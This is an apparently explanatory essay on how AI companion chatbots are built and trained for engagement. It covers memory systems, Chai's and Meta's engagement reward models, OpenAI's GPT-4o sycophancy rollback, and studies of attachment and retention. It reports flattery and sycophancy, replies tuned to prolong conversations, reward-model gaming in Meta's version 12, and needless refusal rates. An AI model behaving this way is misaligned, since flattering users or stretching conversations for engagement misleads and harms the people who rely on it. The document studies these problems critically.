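When a chatbot looks like a machine, claiming painful experiences of its own can make users feel less close to it than recounting someone else's. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 Korean students go through a scripted session with an AI counsellor. The counsellor either stated facts, recounted a painful experience that someone else had described to it, or claimed the experience and the hurt as its own. When its picture showed a faceless machine, students rated their intimacy with it at 3.3, 4.2 and 3.5 out of 7, in that order. When the picture showed a woman, the ratings rose from 2.9 to 3.4 to 4.1. The machine's 4.2 comes from only 31 students, after the researchers removed 21 suspicious responses from that group. Students replied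 by pressing buttons, so the experiment measured how close they felt, not what they would have confided.

A chatbot's self-disclosure may also need to come with emotional support. *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* compared partners that offered emotional support, self-disclosure, both or neither. Jang and colleagues report that a chatbot's self-disclosure was counterproductive for reducing stress when it came without emotional support.

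Knowing that they are talking to software can also affect how much users confide. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) asked 492 university students in Germany to exchange answers to a series of questions with a partner. The students did not know that the partners' answers had been written in advance, some by real people and others by a language model that had invented six student biographies. In the more personal conversations, the model's answers created more closeness than the human ones, apparently because they revealed more. But this held only when students believed that a person had written them. Students who thought they were talking to an AI felt less close and wrote shorter replies. Their situation is more like that of Replika users, although Replika users chose an AI companion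 and these students did not.

### How chatbot memory works

A language model does not retain a conversation after it replies. Each time a user sends a message, the company's software assembles a block of text as the model's input, and the model generates a reply to it. If a chatbot appears to remember something about a user, the software has usually included that information in the input.

Suppose a user mentions on Monday that her father is having surgery on Friday. The software might save a short fact, such as "father's surgery, Friday", often using a model to select what to keep, or it might store the whole conversation and search it later. A common search method converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the new message. When the user writes on Saturday that she hasn't slept, the software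 adds the saved fact or retrieved passage to the model's input, along with the character's description and the latest messages. The reply can then include a question about how the surgery went.

Guo and colleagues describe MemoryBank, a system for AI companions that stores and searches memories, builds a picture of the user's character, and adjusts how long it keeps each memory according to the memory's age and importance.

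An AI companion may forget a fact because the software never saved it, the search missed it, or the input had no room for it. Rauh and colleagues list claims of "infinite" memory among the misleading statements they found. A company can store as much as it likes, but only a limited amount fits into any one input. Longer inputs also take more computing, which raises costs and gives companies a reason to charge for better memory.

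Users have little control over a memory once it is in the model's input. Guo and colleagues note that telling a model to ignore a memory does not remove it, so the model can still draw on it. To be certain the memory is kept out, a separate step would have to delete it before the model replies.

### Whether being remembered invites more

Memory could encourage users to disclose more. If a chatbot remembers that a user was having surgery, she can talk about how she feels without explaining it again, and asking her how it went invites her to say more. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* adds a psychological reason, drawing on a theory of intimacy in which people grow closer when the response to a disclosure makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. Remembering what a user said can have this effect because it suggests that the chatbot was listening.

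Guo and colleagues interviewed eight people about what their AI companions remembered and forgot. One said that when a character remembers on its own, "It feels like he is a real person". Another liked that her companion asked whether the jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried yet. But while she was happily singing karaoke, it asked "are you okay?" because she had been in a low mood two days before. Others resented reminders of painful episodes they considered closed. Remembering what users disclose can therefore make them more careful about what they say next.

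The one experiment cited here that compares remembering with forgetting only partly supports the idea that a chatbot's memory encourages users to confide. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. Half talked to a "companion" that promised to remember everything and displayed the previous chat, and the other half to a "stranger" that promised to forget. One session covered loneliness and relationships and the other covered hobbies and tastes, in random order.

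The length of people's replies did not differ significantly between the companion (71 words on average) and the stranger (84 words). When the questions about loneliness came first, people were less comfortable with the companion (5.2 out of 7) than with the stranger (5.9). When the easy questions came first, that gap disappeared, and people were keener to go on talking to the companion than to the stranger (5.2 against 4.3 after the second session). Cox and colleagues compare the stranger's appeal to that of someone on a train, whom people can talk to freely because they will never meet again.

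If this result carries over to companion apps, Replika asks about mental health too early, and a company would do better to start with films and music. But the conversations typically lasted about three minutes and differed mostly in whether the chatbot promised to remember them. A companion that brings up the right detail after six months might have a much stronger effect. The stranger's promise to forget was also partly untrue, because the researchers logged everyone's messages to count the words, though they did not read them. Users who confide in a chatbot because it says it will forget can't check that claim.

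### Features that users ask for

Rauh and colleagues present these features mainly as ways to keep users engaged and spending, but their data also shows that some users want a character that seems human and remembers what they say. They searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps and, for each app and type of behaviour, examined the 20 that best matched. Among these, favourable comments on human-like features outnumbered complaints by an average of 5.5 to 3.2 per app. One reviewer praised Replika because it "feels your emotions". On memory, reviewers complained that the apps forgot too much, and one was tired of having to remind Linky "constantly". Because the researchers examined only the closest matches, the counts don't measure how common these views are.

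Users who feel heard may also be getting what they wanted. In a study by Ho, Hancock and Miner, participants benefited from talking about their feelings even when they believed the listener was a program. If a diary entry or a well-timed question helps someone put a worry into words, it serves both the company's interest in disclosure and the user's interest in relief, at least for that conversation.

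In *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 people, most of them women, about the AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. It confessed its love almost at once and used pet names from the first or second exchange. Many of the women wanted intimacy but found this inauthentic because they expected a relationship to develop gradually. They also disliked having to keep reminding it of past conversations. Users may therefore confide less when a company pushes for closeness too early than when it waits.

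Users' control over memory is a better test of whose interests a feature serves than how human the feature seems. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees wanted the companion to ask before using what it remembered, and others wanted to inspect, correct or delete its memories. With such controls, users would keep most of what they like about being remembered, and they might even find it easier to confide. The tester of Paradot, by contrast, could not view the app's memories without paying for an upgrade.

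## Training chatbots to keep people talking

A designer can add a diary or a notification by hand, but a language model generates its own replies, so a company that wants more engaging replies has to influence them indirectly. It needs a measure of the behaviour it wants from users and a way to favour replies that increase it. The measure is usually based on engagement, or how much people use the product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days active.

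### XiaoIce's turns per session

Zhou and colleagues judged the chatbot XiaoIce by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges with a user in one sitting. They used this measure because a chat about a failed romance has no right outcome, whereas engineers can judge a ticket-booking program by how often it books the right ticket. They treated a conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn, XiaoIce's software picks a reply or a skill, such as recommending a song, and the user's response determines the reward. By their measure, the best way of choosing is the one that produces the most turns.

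The engineers knew that a chatbot could inflate this metric by repeatedly replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" This can draw out a conversation, but few people return to such a chatbot. Useful skills bring people back but shorten conversations, because a user who asks about the weather and gets a good answer has less reason to keep talking. To favour long-term engagement, the engineers averaged turns over millions of users and periods of one to six months. They also tracked the number of active users, because people who give up on a chatbot have no later sessions to lower the average.

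Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce averaged 5 turns per session at its launch in 2014 and 23 by August 2016, and the average was still 23 in 2018. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in Microsoft's own study. One Chinese user's session lasted 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours, and *From Eliza to XiaoIce* presents such long sessions as a sign of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. Yet Microsoft also introduced a 30-minute limit on sessions to protect users' health. It had to set this limit separately because every extra turn raises the average, however long the user has already been talking.

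### How Chai turned behaviour into labels

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how the company got its chatbot to hold those people's interest. They describe retention, the share of users still active after a given time, as the measure that companies often want to improve most. But finding out how many users are still active after 30 days takes 30 days, so Chai also used a measure that it could read within hours, the mean conversation length:

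mean conversation length = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|) ÷ n

Here n is the number of sessions, and |C₁| is the number of messages the user sent in the first session. For example, three sessions with 4, 6 and 20 user messages have a mean length of 10.

The mean can tell engineers that one chatbot does better than another, but not which replies made the difference. Other developers pay people to compare replies, which is slow and expensive. Chai instead took its labels from what users did next. One rule counts a reply as engaging if the user goes on to send at least a certain number of further messages. If that number is two, a chat with six user messages and six replies gets these labels:

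| Reply | User messages that follow | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

(The formula printed in the paper gives the fifth reply both labels, but the rule in words is clear.)

The rule doesn't distinguish between reasons a conversation ended, such as the user getting bored or her bus arriving. Over millions of conversations, such accidents should roughly cancel out. Goodbyes won't, because a message like "Sleep well" nearly always comes at the end of a chat, so the rule nearly always marks it as a failure.

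Chai then used the labels to train a reward model, a model that scores chatbot replies. The score is an estimate of the probability that a reply will earn a 1, given the conversation so far:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁ … uᵢ, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

In this formula, rᵢ is the reply, yᵢ is its label, and the u's and earlier r's are the messages and replies that came before it.

When a user sends a message, the chatbot generates several replies, the reward model scores each one, and Chai shows the user only the one with the highest score. Suppose a user writes that she has had an awful day at work and should go to bed. The reward model might give "Get some sleep" a score of 0.35, "That sounds rough" 0.52, "Mine was awful too" 0.60 and "What did your boss do?" 0.81 (these scores are invented). She sees the question about her boss. Choosing a reply this way doesn't change the chatbot, because Chai only discards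 the other three replies.

Choosing from sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about 14% but took roughly four times the computing. When Chai deliberately delayed replies, conversations became 3% shorter with a one-second delay and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. The company stayed with four candidates.

### Longer chats and returning users

Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare their behavior. According to the paper's summary, the reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. In the tests the paper describes in detail, however, the reward model alone lengthened conversations by about 50% at most. These gains are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Chai does not give the underlying retention rate, so a 30% gain might mean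 that 13 users in 100 were still active after a month instead of 10.

The most informative test compared three reward models over 30 days. Chai's app has a button that replaces a reply with a new one, and the company treated pressing it as a sign of dissatisfaction. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would not press the button, and the third whether both would happen.

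| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not replace the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. This difference suggests that many users return because the app gives them fewer bad replies, not because the conversation is hard to stop. The star-rating results also suggest this. Training the reward model to predict top ratings barely lengthened conversations, while training it to predict ratings of at least three stars out of four lengthened them by about 10%.

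Chai's measure of conversation length also leaves out the users who matter most for understanding attachment. Half of the app's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but a few were so long that they would have distorted the average, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, more than 6,000 of the app's 531,044 conversations (1.2%) were longer than 500 messages, and about 500 were longer than 5,000.

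More data helped Chai more than a bigger reward model did. Ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. A company whose users talk a lot therefore collects the data it needs to make them talk more. However, Chai shared this advantage by publicly releasing its dataset of 50 million partial conversations.

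### Meta's fifteen generations

Meta has used a more elaborate version of this method on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from its own Llama 3.1, Meta developed 15 generations of the model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. The stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement.

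Meta measures breadth by dividing a test into periods and calculating the share of periods in which each person used the product. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7. Breadth is the average of these scores across everyone in the group. Depth is the group's total engagement divided by the number of people who used the product at least once. Meta does not disclose whether it measures engagement in messages, minutes or something else.

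Total messages and average messages per user can move in opposite directions. If 50 people send 1,000 messages, the average is 20. If a new model attracts ten more people and the total rises to 1,080, the average falls to 18.

No equation connects a small change in a model's internal settings to whether someone opens Instagram on Thursday, so Meta trains other models to stand in for engagement. The main one learns from paid annotators, who see two replies to the same conversation and choose the more engaging. It gives each reply a score so that the difference between two scores predicts the annotators' choice:

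P(annotator chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, annotators should be equally likely to choose either one. If one reply leads by a point, they should choose it about 73% of the time. The predictions are rough. By the end of 2024, the model agreed with annotators on 65% of comparisons from live chats, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, such as react with a thumbs-up or a heart, or reply within ten minutes.

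Meta begins training each new generation of its chatbot with conversations from the previous one. Its software generates several new replies to each conversation and keeps high-scoring ones as examples for the new chatbot to imitate. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies, the preference model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Chai's method only filters a chatbot's replies and does not change the chatbot itself.

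Meta compared the new models with their predecessors in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the eight models released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different models.

Version 12 was the exception, leaving breadth unchanged and reducing depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations with real users, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on Meta's internal test conversations. Training had raised the score in ways that did not please users, and version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat any rate above 65% as a warning.

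### Why Meta limited its use of user signals

Meta decided against using signals from users directly in reinforcement learning, although a thumbs-up looks like a more direct sign of what users want than an annotator's opinion. It used two such signals, continuing the chat and giving a thumbs-up, only to help select examples.

Nie and colleagues found that people rarely approve a clarifying question but often approve the answer that follows, so a model that learns from thumbs-ups will favour long answers over useful questions. Approval rates also differ between activities such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so a reward model can predict approval well from the activity without assessing the reply. It can also base its predictions on how happy the user was before the latest reply.

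Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. Nie and colleagues warn that training on these ratings rewards flattery. It also favours goodbyes, whereas Chai's rule counts "Sleep well" as a failure because nothing follows it.

Some of Meta's gains had little to do with closeness. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which could also send pictures unprompted and had other improvements, added another 2.1%. Over the 15 generations, needless refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The tests don't show how much of the growth came from the more positive tone, and Meta's engagement measures can't show whether users were better off.

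### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

The best-known failure of training on users' approval involved ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

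Like Meta, OpenAI scores a model's replies during reinforcement learning, but it combines several scores, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes reduced the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving more weight to users' approval can lead training to favor flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

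Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company's standard evaluations looked good and people in the A/B test liked it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company relied on the A/B test and released the model. It had already conceded in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

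These accounts don't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. The same update changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent information, and OpenAI initially thought each change may have contributed. Users' approval had also shaped GPT-4o before April. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned against overusing it, but users liked the results and engineers continued.

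### What the A/B test rewarded

OpenAI has said that it looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, but not how much these mattered in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said some colleagues found this odd at the time. By that April, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

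Engineers narrowed many candidate versions of the April update to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

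This reporting adds to OpenAI's explanation by showing that a company can train a model without any score for engagement and still optimise for engagement when it decides what to release. Chai generates four replies and shows the one most likely to keep a user talking. OpenAI made a similar choice between several versions of a model, releasing one that did well partly because it brought people back. The effect of a single choice may be small, but these effects can accumulate because each new version starts from the last one chosen.

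The late-March version that OpenAI restored also had this problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But return rates can't confirm this, because they don't distinguish someone who comes back every day to finish a thesis from someone who comes back because the chatbot always takes their side.

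### Why ratings in the moment mislead

One problem with thumbs-up ratings is that users can give them within seconds but may need weeks to find out whether the advice was any good. If someone has quarrelled with her sister, "You were right to walk out" will probably please her more that night than a question about how her sister saw it. The company never learns whether the two are speaking again a month later.

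Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on immediate preferences. Replies that feel supportive get higher ratings, and agreeing with someone is an easy way to seem supportive. Companies could ask users later about regret, clarity or progress towards their goals, but if a user is happier after a month and 300 replies, it is hard to tell which replies helped. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Immediate ratings are plentiful and each applies to a particular reply, so training tends to rely on them.

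Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being. Users could choose whether to use it and could overrule its advice, which would reduce the risk of a company deciding what is good for people who never asked it to. The mode would help users who most enjoy being agreed with less, because they have the least reason to switch it on.

An experiment that didn't involve companion chatbots supports the idea that training for approval can have harmful side effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience, played by another model, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. They tried two training methods and checked for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product.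 Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

The 188.6% increase in disinformation in social media posts comes from one model, Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. With the same training, the other model, Llama, produced less disinformation than before (5.5% instead of 7.8%). So the side effects were common in this experiment, but whether they appeared depended on the model. The simulated audience judged single messages, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot for months.

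### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but some users found it cold.

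OpenAI still faced pressure to increase use. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to a memo, the goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. This gives people more control, but it also lets the company offer warmth again without making it the default.

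Later changes to ChatGPT could both reduce and increase engagement. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 included guardrails to discourage the kind of relationships users had formed with GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* described a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, that asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions but drew on more of the information ChatGPT had about the user. Cutting those questions suggests that OpenAI wanted more than just longer conversations, though greater personalisation could give people more reason to return.

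OpenAI still has strong reasons to care whether people keep talking to ChatGPT. ChatGPT missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and losing subscribers remained a problem, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### Purpose, by-product or better conversation

A chatbot can become warmer and more engaging because the company trained it to keep people talking. Warmth can also be a by-product, if the company trains the chatbot on what users like in the moment and they like flattery. People may also talk more because the conversation has improved and they enjoy it or find it useful.

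*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 adults living in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. It describes these systems as "optimized to deepen engagement". Its interviews and diaries can show how people came to rely on a chatbot, but not whether its maker trained it to keep them talking, as critics sometimes assume.

The engineers behind XiaoIce, Chai and Meta's characters state that they meant to keep people talking. The evidence on GPT-4o is mixed. OpenAI's account of the training is consistent with engagement being a by-product, but the reporting on HH suggests that the company chose the model partly for the rate at which users came back. Internal documents would be needed to show how much weight OpenAI gave that rate relative to users' stated preferences.

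A company could test whether short-term ratings cause flattery by training two models that differ only in whether they learned from those ratings, then comparing how often each agrees with users who are wrong. OpenAI's April update doesn't provide this comparison because it changed too many things at once.

Researchers could also test any chatbot on conversations that the user would benefit from ending, even without seeing how its maker trained it. If a user writes that she has to be up at six, a model that has learned to prolong conversations should ask another question more often than one that has learned to be helpful. A high rate of extra questions would not prove that the company meant to prolong conversations, however, since training on users' thumbs-up ratings might produce the same habit.

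A company could test whether users simply prefer better conversation by asking the same people to judge a reply immediately and again a month later. Their opinions should mostly stay the same if the conversation is better, but if they were responding to flattery, more of them should come to regret the advice or find the praise empty. The delay matters because a warm chatbot's appeal may fade within weeks, and Meta's tests lasted only seven days.

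Varying warmth and competence separately would also help. Chai's experiment comes closest, because avoiding replies that users rejected did more for retention than prolonging the conversation. Some of that effect probably reflects better conversation, since people replace replies that are confused or repetitive, but they can also replace a reply because it told them something true that they didn't want to hear.

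## Does closeness make users stay?

Chai could count who came back to its app after 30 days, but its tests didn't measure how close those people felt to its characters. Academic researchers can ask users how close they feel, but usually only the company knows who renews a subscription. Most researchers therefore ask users whether they expect to keep using the app.

### What users expect to do

For *Loneliness to consumption intention*, Yao, Tian and Kim (2026) surveyed 393 adults in China who used companion apps at least twice a week. The survey used 15 statements to measure each person's bond with the companion, covering how human it seemed, how well it responded to feelings and how intimate the relationship felt. Other statements covered whether people intended to keep using the app and whether they would pay for features that would enrich the relationship.

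The researchers used standardised coefficients to show how closely these answers were related. A coefficient of 0.5 means that someone who scores one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on one measure tends to score half a standard deviation higher on the other, if the model's other measures are equal.

| Link | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Loneliness and bond | 0.18 |
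| Feeling far from one's ideal self and bond | 0.39 |
| Bond and willingness to pay | 0.67 |
| Bond and intention to keep using the app | 0.81 |
| Escapism and willingness to pay | −0.02 |
| Escapism and intention to keep using the app | 0.03 |

The bond is very strongly linked to both intentions, by the standards of a survey. Loneliness matters much less. On these figures, dissatisfaction with oneself predicts who bonds with a companion better than loneliness does.

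Escapism here means using the app to get away from stress and problems. When the researchers analysed it alone, it was linked to both intentions, but the link disappeared once they accounted for users' bond with the companion. Escapism and bonding are hard to separate because people who bonded with a companion also tended to use it to escape (a correlation of 0.69).

*Effects of attractions and social attributes on peoples’ usage intention* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 1,553 responses about chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who felt they had a relationship with the chatbot, or got emotional support from it, were more inclined to keep using it and more dependent on it. But someone who likes an assistant's warmth may also like its help with work, and would then have a reason to stay even without the warmth.

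### Why one questionnaire can't show retention

Both surveys collected each person's answers in one sitting, and neither tracked what people did afterwards. Yao and colleagues say they measured willingness to pay, not spending. Someone who feels close to a companion can intend to keep it and still delete the app a few months later.

Using a companion more may also make people feel closer to it. In *Connect With Me* (Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues, 2021), 58 people chatted with Replika for at least five minutes a day over two weeks. Those who chatted for longer, or more intensely, felt more connected to it. The participants chose how much to chat beyond the minimum, so those who liked Replika may have chatted more. But if time spent with a companion does create closeness, loyal users will report strong bonds even if those bonds aren't why they stay.

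Answering habits can inflate the figures too, because some people agree with most statements they see. Yao and colleagues checked for this with three statements about making decisions carefully, a topic unrelated to AI companions. Answers to these should have barely correlated with the main measures, but the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.46. Adjusting for them reduced the correlation between bond and intended use only from 0.72 to 0.65, so answering habits explain some of the link but probably not most.

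A more basic problem is that the survey in China covered only people who still used an app at least twice a week, so it left out anyone who had grown close to a companion and then quit. About 42% of respondents had used these apps for less than three months, and fewer than 10% for more than a year.

Users who bond with a companion aren't necessarily loyal to the company that runs it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companion at first, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. If people carry their way of relating to companions from one app to another, a rival app could win a new user's affection fairly quickly. However, the participants still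 had their own companions, so the study didn't test whether anyone would switch.

### Character.AI users a year later

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and contacted them again about 12 months later to see who had stayed. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had quit.

The researchers tested whether three measures taken at the start predicted who would stay: how intensively people used chatbots, whether companionship was their main reason for using them, and how comfortable they were disclosing personal matters. Of the 439 people, 331 stayed and 108 quit, so the odds of staying were about 3 to 1. The results are odds ratios, where 1 would mean that a measure made no difference to those odds and 2 would mean that they doubled.

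| Measured at the start | Odds ratio for staying | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | 1.95 | 1.45 to 2.64 |
| Companionship as main use | 1.03 | 0.81 to 1.31 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.85 | 0.66 to 1.09 |

Intensity made a large difference. A user roughly one standard deviation more intensive had about an 86% chance of staying, compared with 75%. Companionship and self-disclosure made no detectable difference, although the intervals include modest effects in either direction.

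In this study, people who confided in a chatbot stayed no longer than their hours of use alone would predict. If intimacy were a source of profit separate from attention, they should have stayed longer.

Only one of the intensity scale's seven questions, however, is about time spent. Others cover how many chatbots the user feels at ease discussing private matters with, whether they feel out of touch after a break, and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. Missing something when it is gone is a large part of attachment, so the odds ratio of 1.95 may partly reflect attachment. When the researchers held intensity equal, they may have removed much of the closeness they wanted to test. But the scale also covers whether chatting is part of a daily routine, which could be true of a habit without affection. Analyzing the seven questions separately would help distinguish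 attachment from habit.

Controlling for intensity of use could also hide an effect that works through intensity. If confiding leads people to chat every day, and chatting every day leads them to stay, confiding would look irrelevant in a comparison of people who chat equally often. But the study gives little support to the first step, since self-disclosure at the start didn't predict more intensive use a year later (a coefficient of −0.03). Companionship use did predict more intensive use (0.40) when the researchers relied on the reason people selected from a list, but not when they classified people's own descriptions of their relationships with chatbots (0.03).

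There is better evidence that regular use often leads to closeness than that closeness makes users stay. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship (0.32) and disclosed more (0.28). Among the 331 who stayed, the number whose descriptions mentioned companionship rose from 173 to 217. These findings fit the two-week Replika study.

### The people who disappeared

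Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants never answered the second survey, mainly because about 60% of them had become inactive on the site, which had little to do with chatbots. Of the roughly 478 people the researchers could still reach, 439, or about 92%, took part again.

Even so, intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the follow-up. The true link between intensity and staying would be weaker than the study found if the intensive users who left Prolific had also quit Character.AI, and it could be stronger if they had kept using the app. Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it, but no correction can fully make up for the missing data. Their results table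 also reports a figure from this correction for the other three outcomes but not for quitting.

It is also not entirely clear what the 108 had quit. Zhang and colleagues describe them in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. The difference matters a great deal to a company, because someone who moves a favourite character to a rival app is still attached but is no longer a customer.

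The study mainly examined well-being. Intensive use, companionship and self-disclosure at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later. But people who kept up high levels of any of the three reported slightly lower well-being, mostly because they also spent less time with other people in person. The indirect associations were small, at −0.02 to −0.03. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and final well-being in the same survey, so chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or people who were seeing less of their friends may have turned to chatbots.

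### An experiment with warmth

An experiment can separate a chatbot's effects on people from differences in who chooses to use it, which surveys can't do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot that were more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking AI acts as if it wants a personal bond, for example by showing emotion, claiming experiences of its own or expressing investment in the user.

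They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, and trained a single list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations at one layer makes the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the cold reply more likely:

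new activations = old activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added to the activations. For example, if two activations are 0.2 and −1.0 and the matching numbers in v are 0.5 and 0.4 (all invented), setting λ to 0.5 changes the activations to 0.45 and −0.8. The model then continues as usual from the new values.

Written instructions such as "be friendly" could also change a model's tone, but a user can override them. When the researchers simulated users asking for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A trial needs this stability because each participant has to keep getting the version they were assigned.

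The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each setting. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model had access to summaries of earlier chats.

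The table shows how much higher people scored with the two warm settings than with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
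| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The trial used the sadness score to measure separation distress. It assigned people to the AIs at random, so the difference can't be due to lonelier or friendlier people picking the warmer one. A company can therefore make people more attached to its chatbot by making it warmer.

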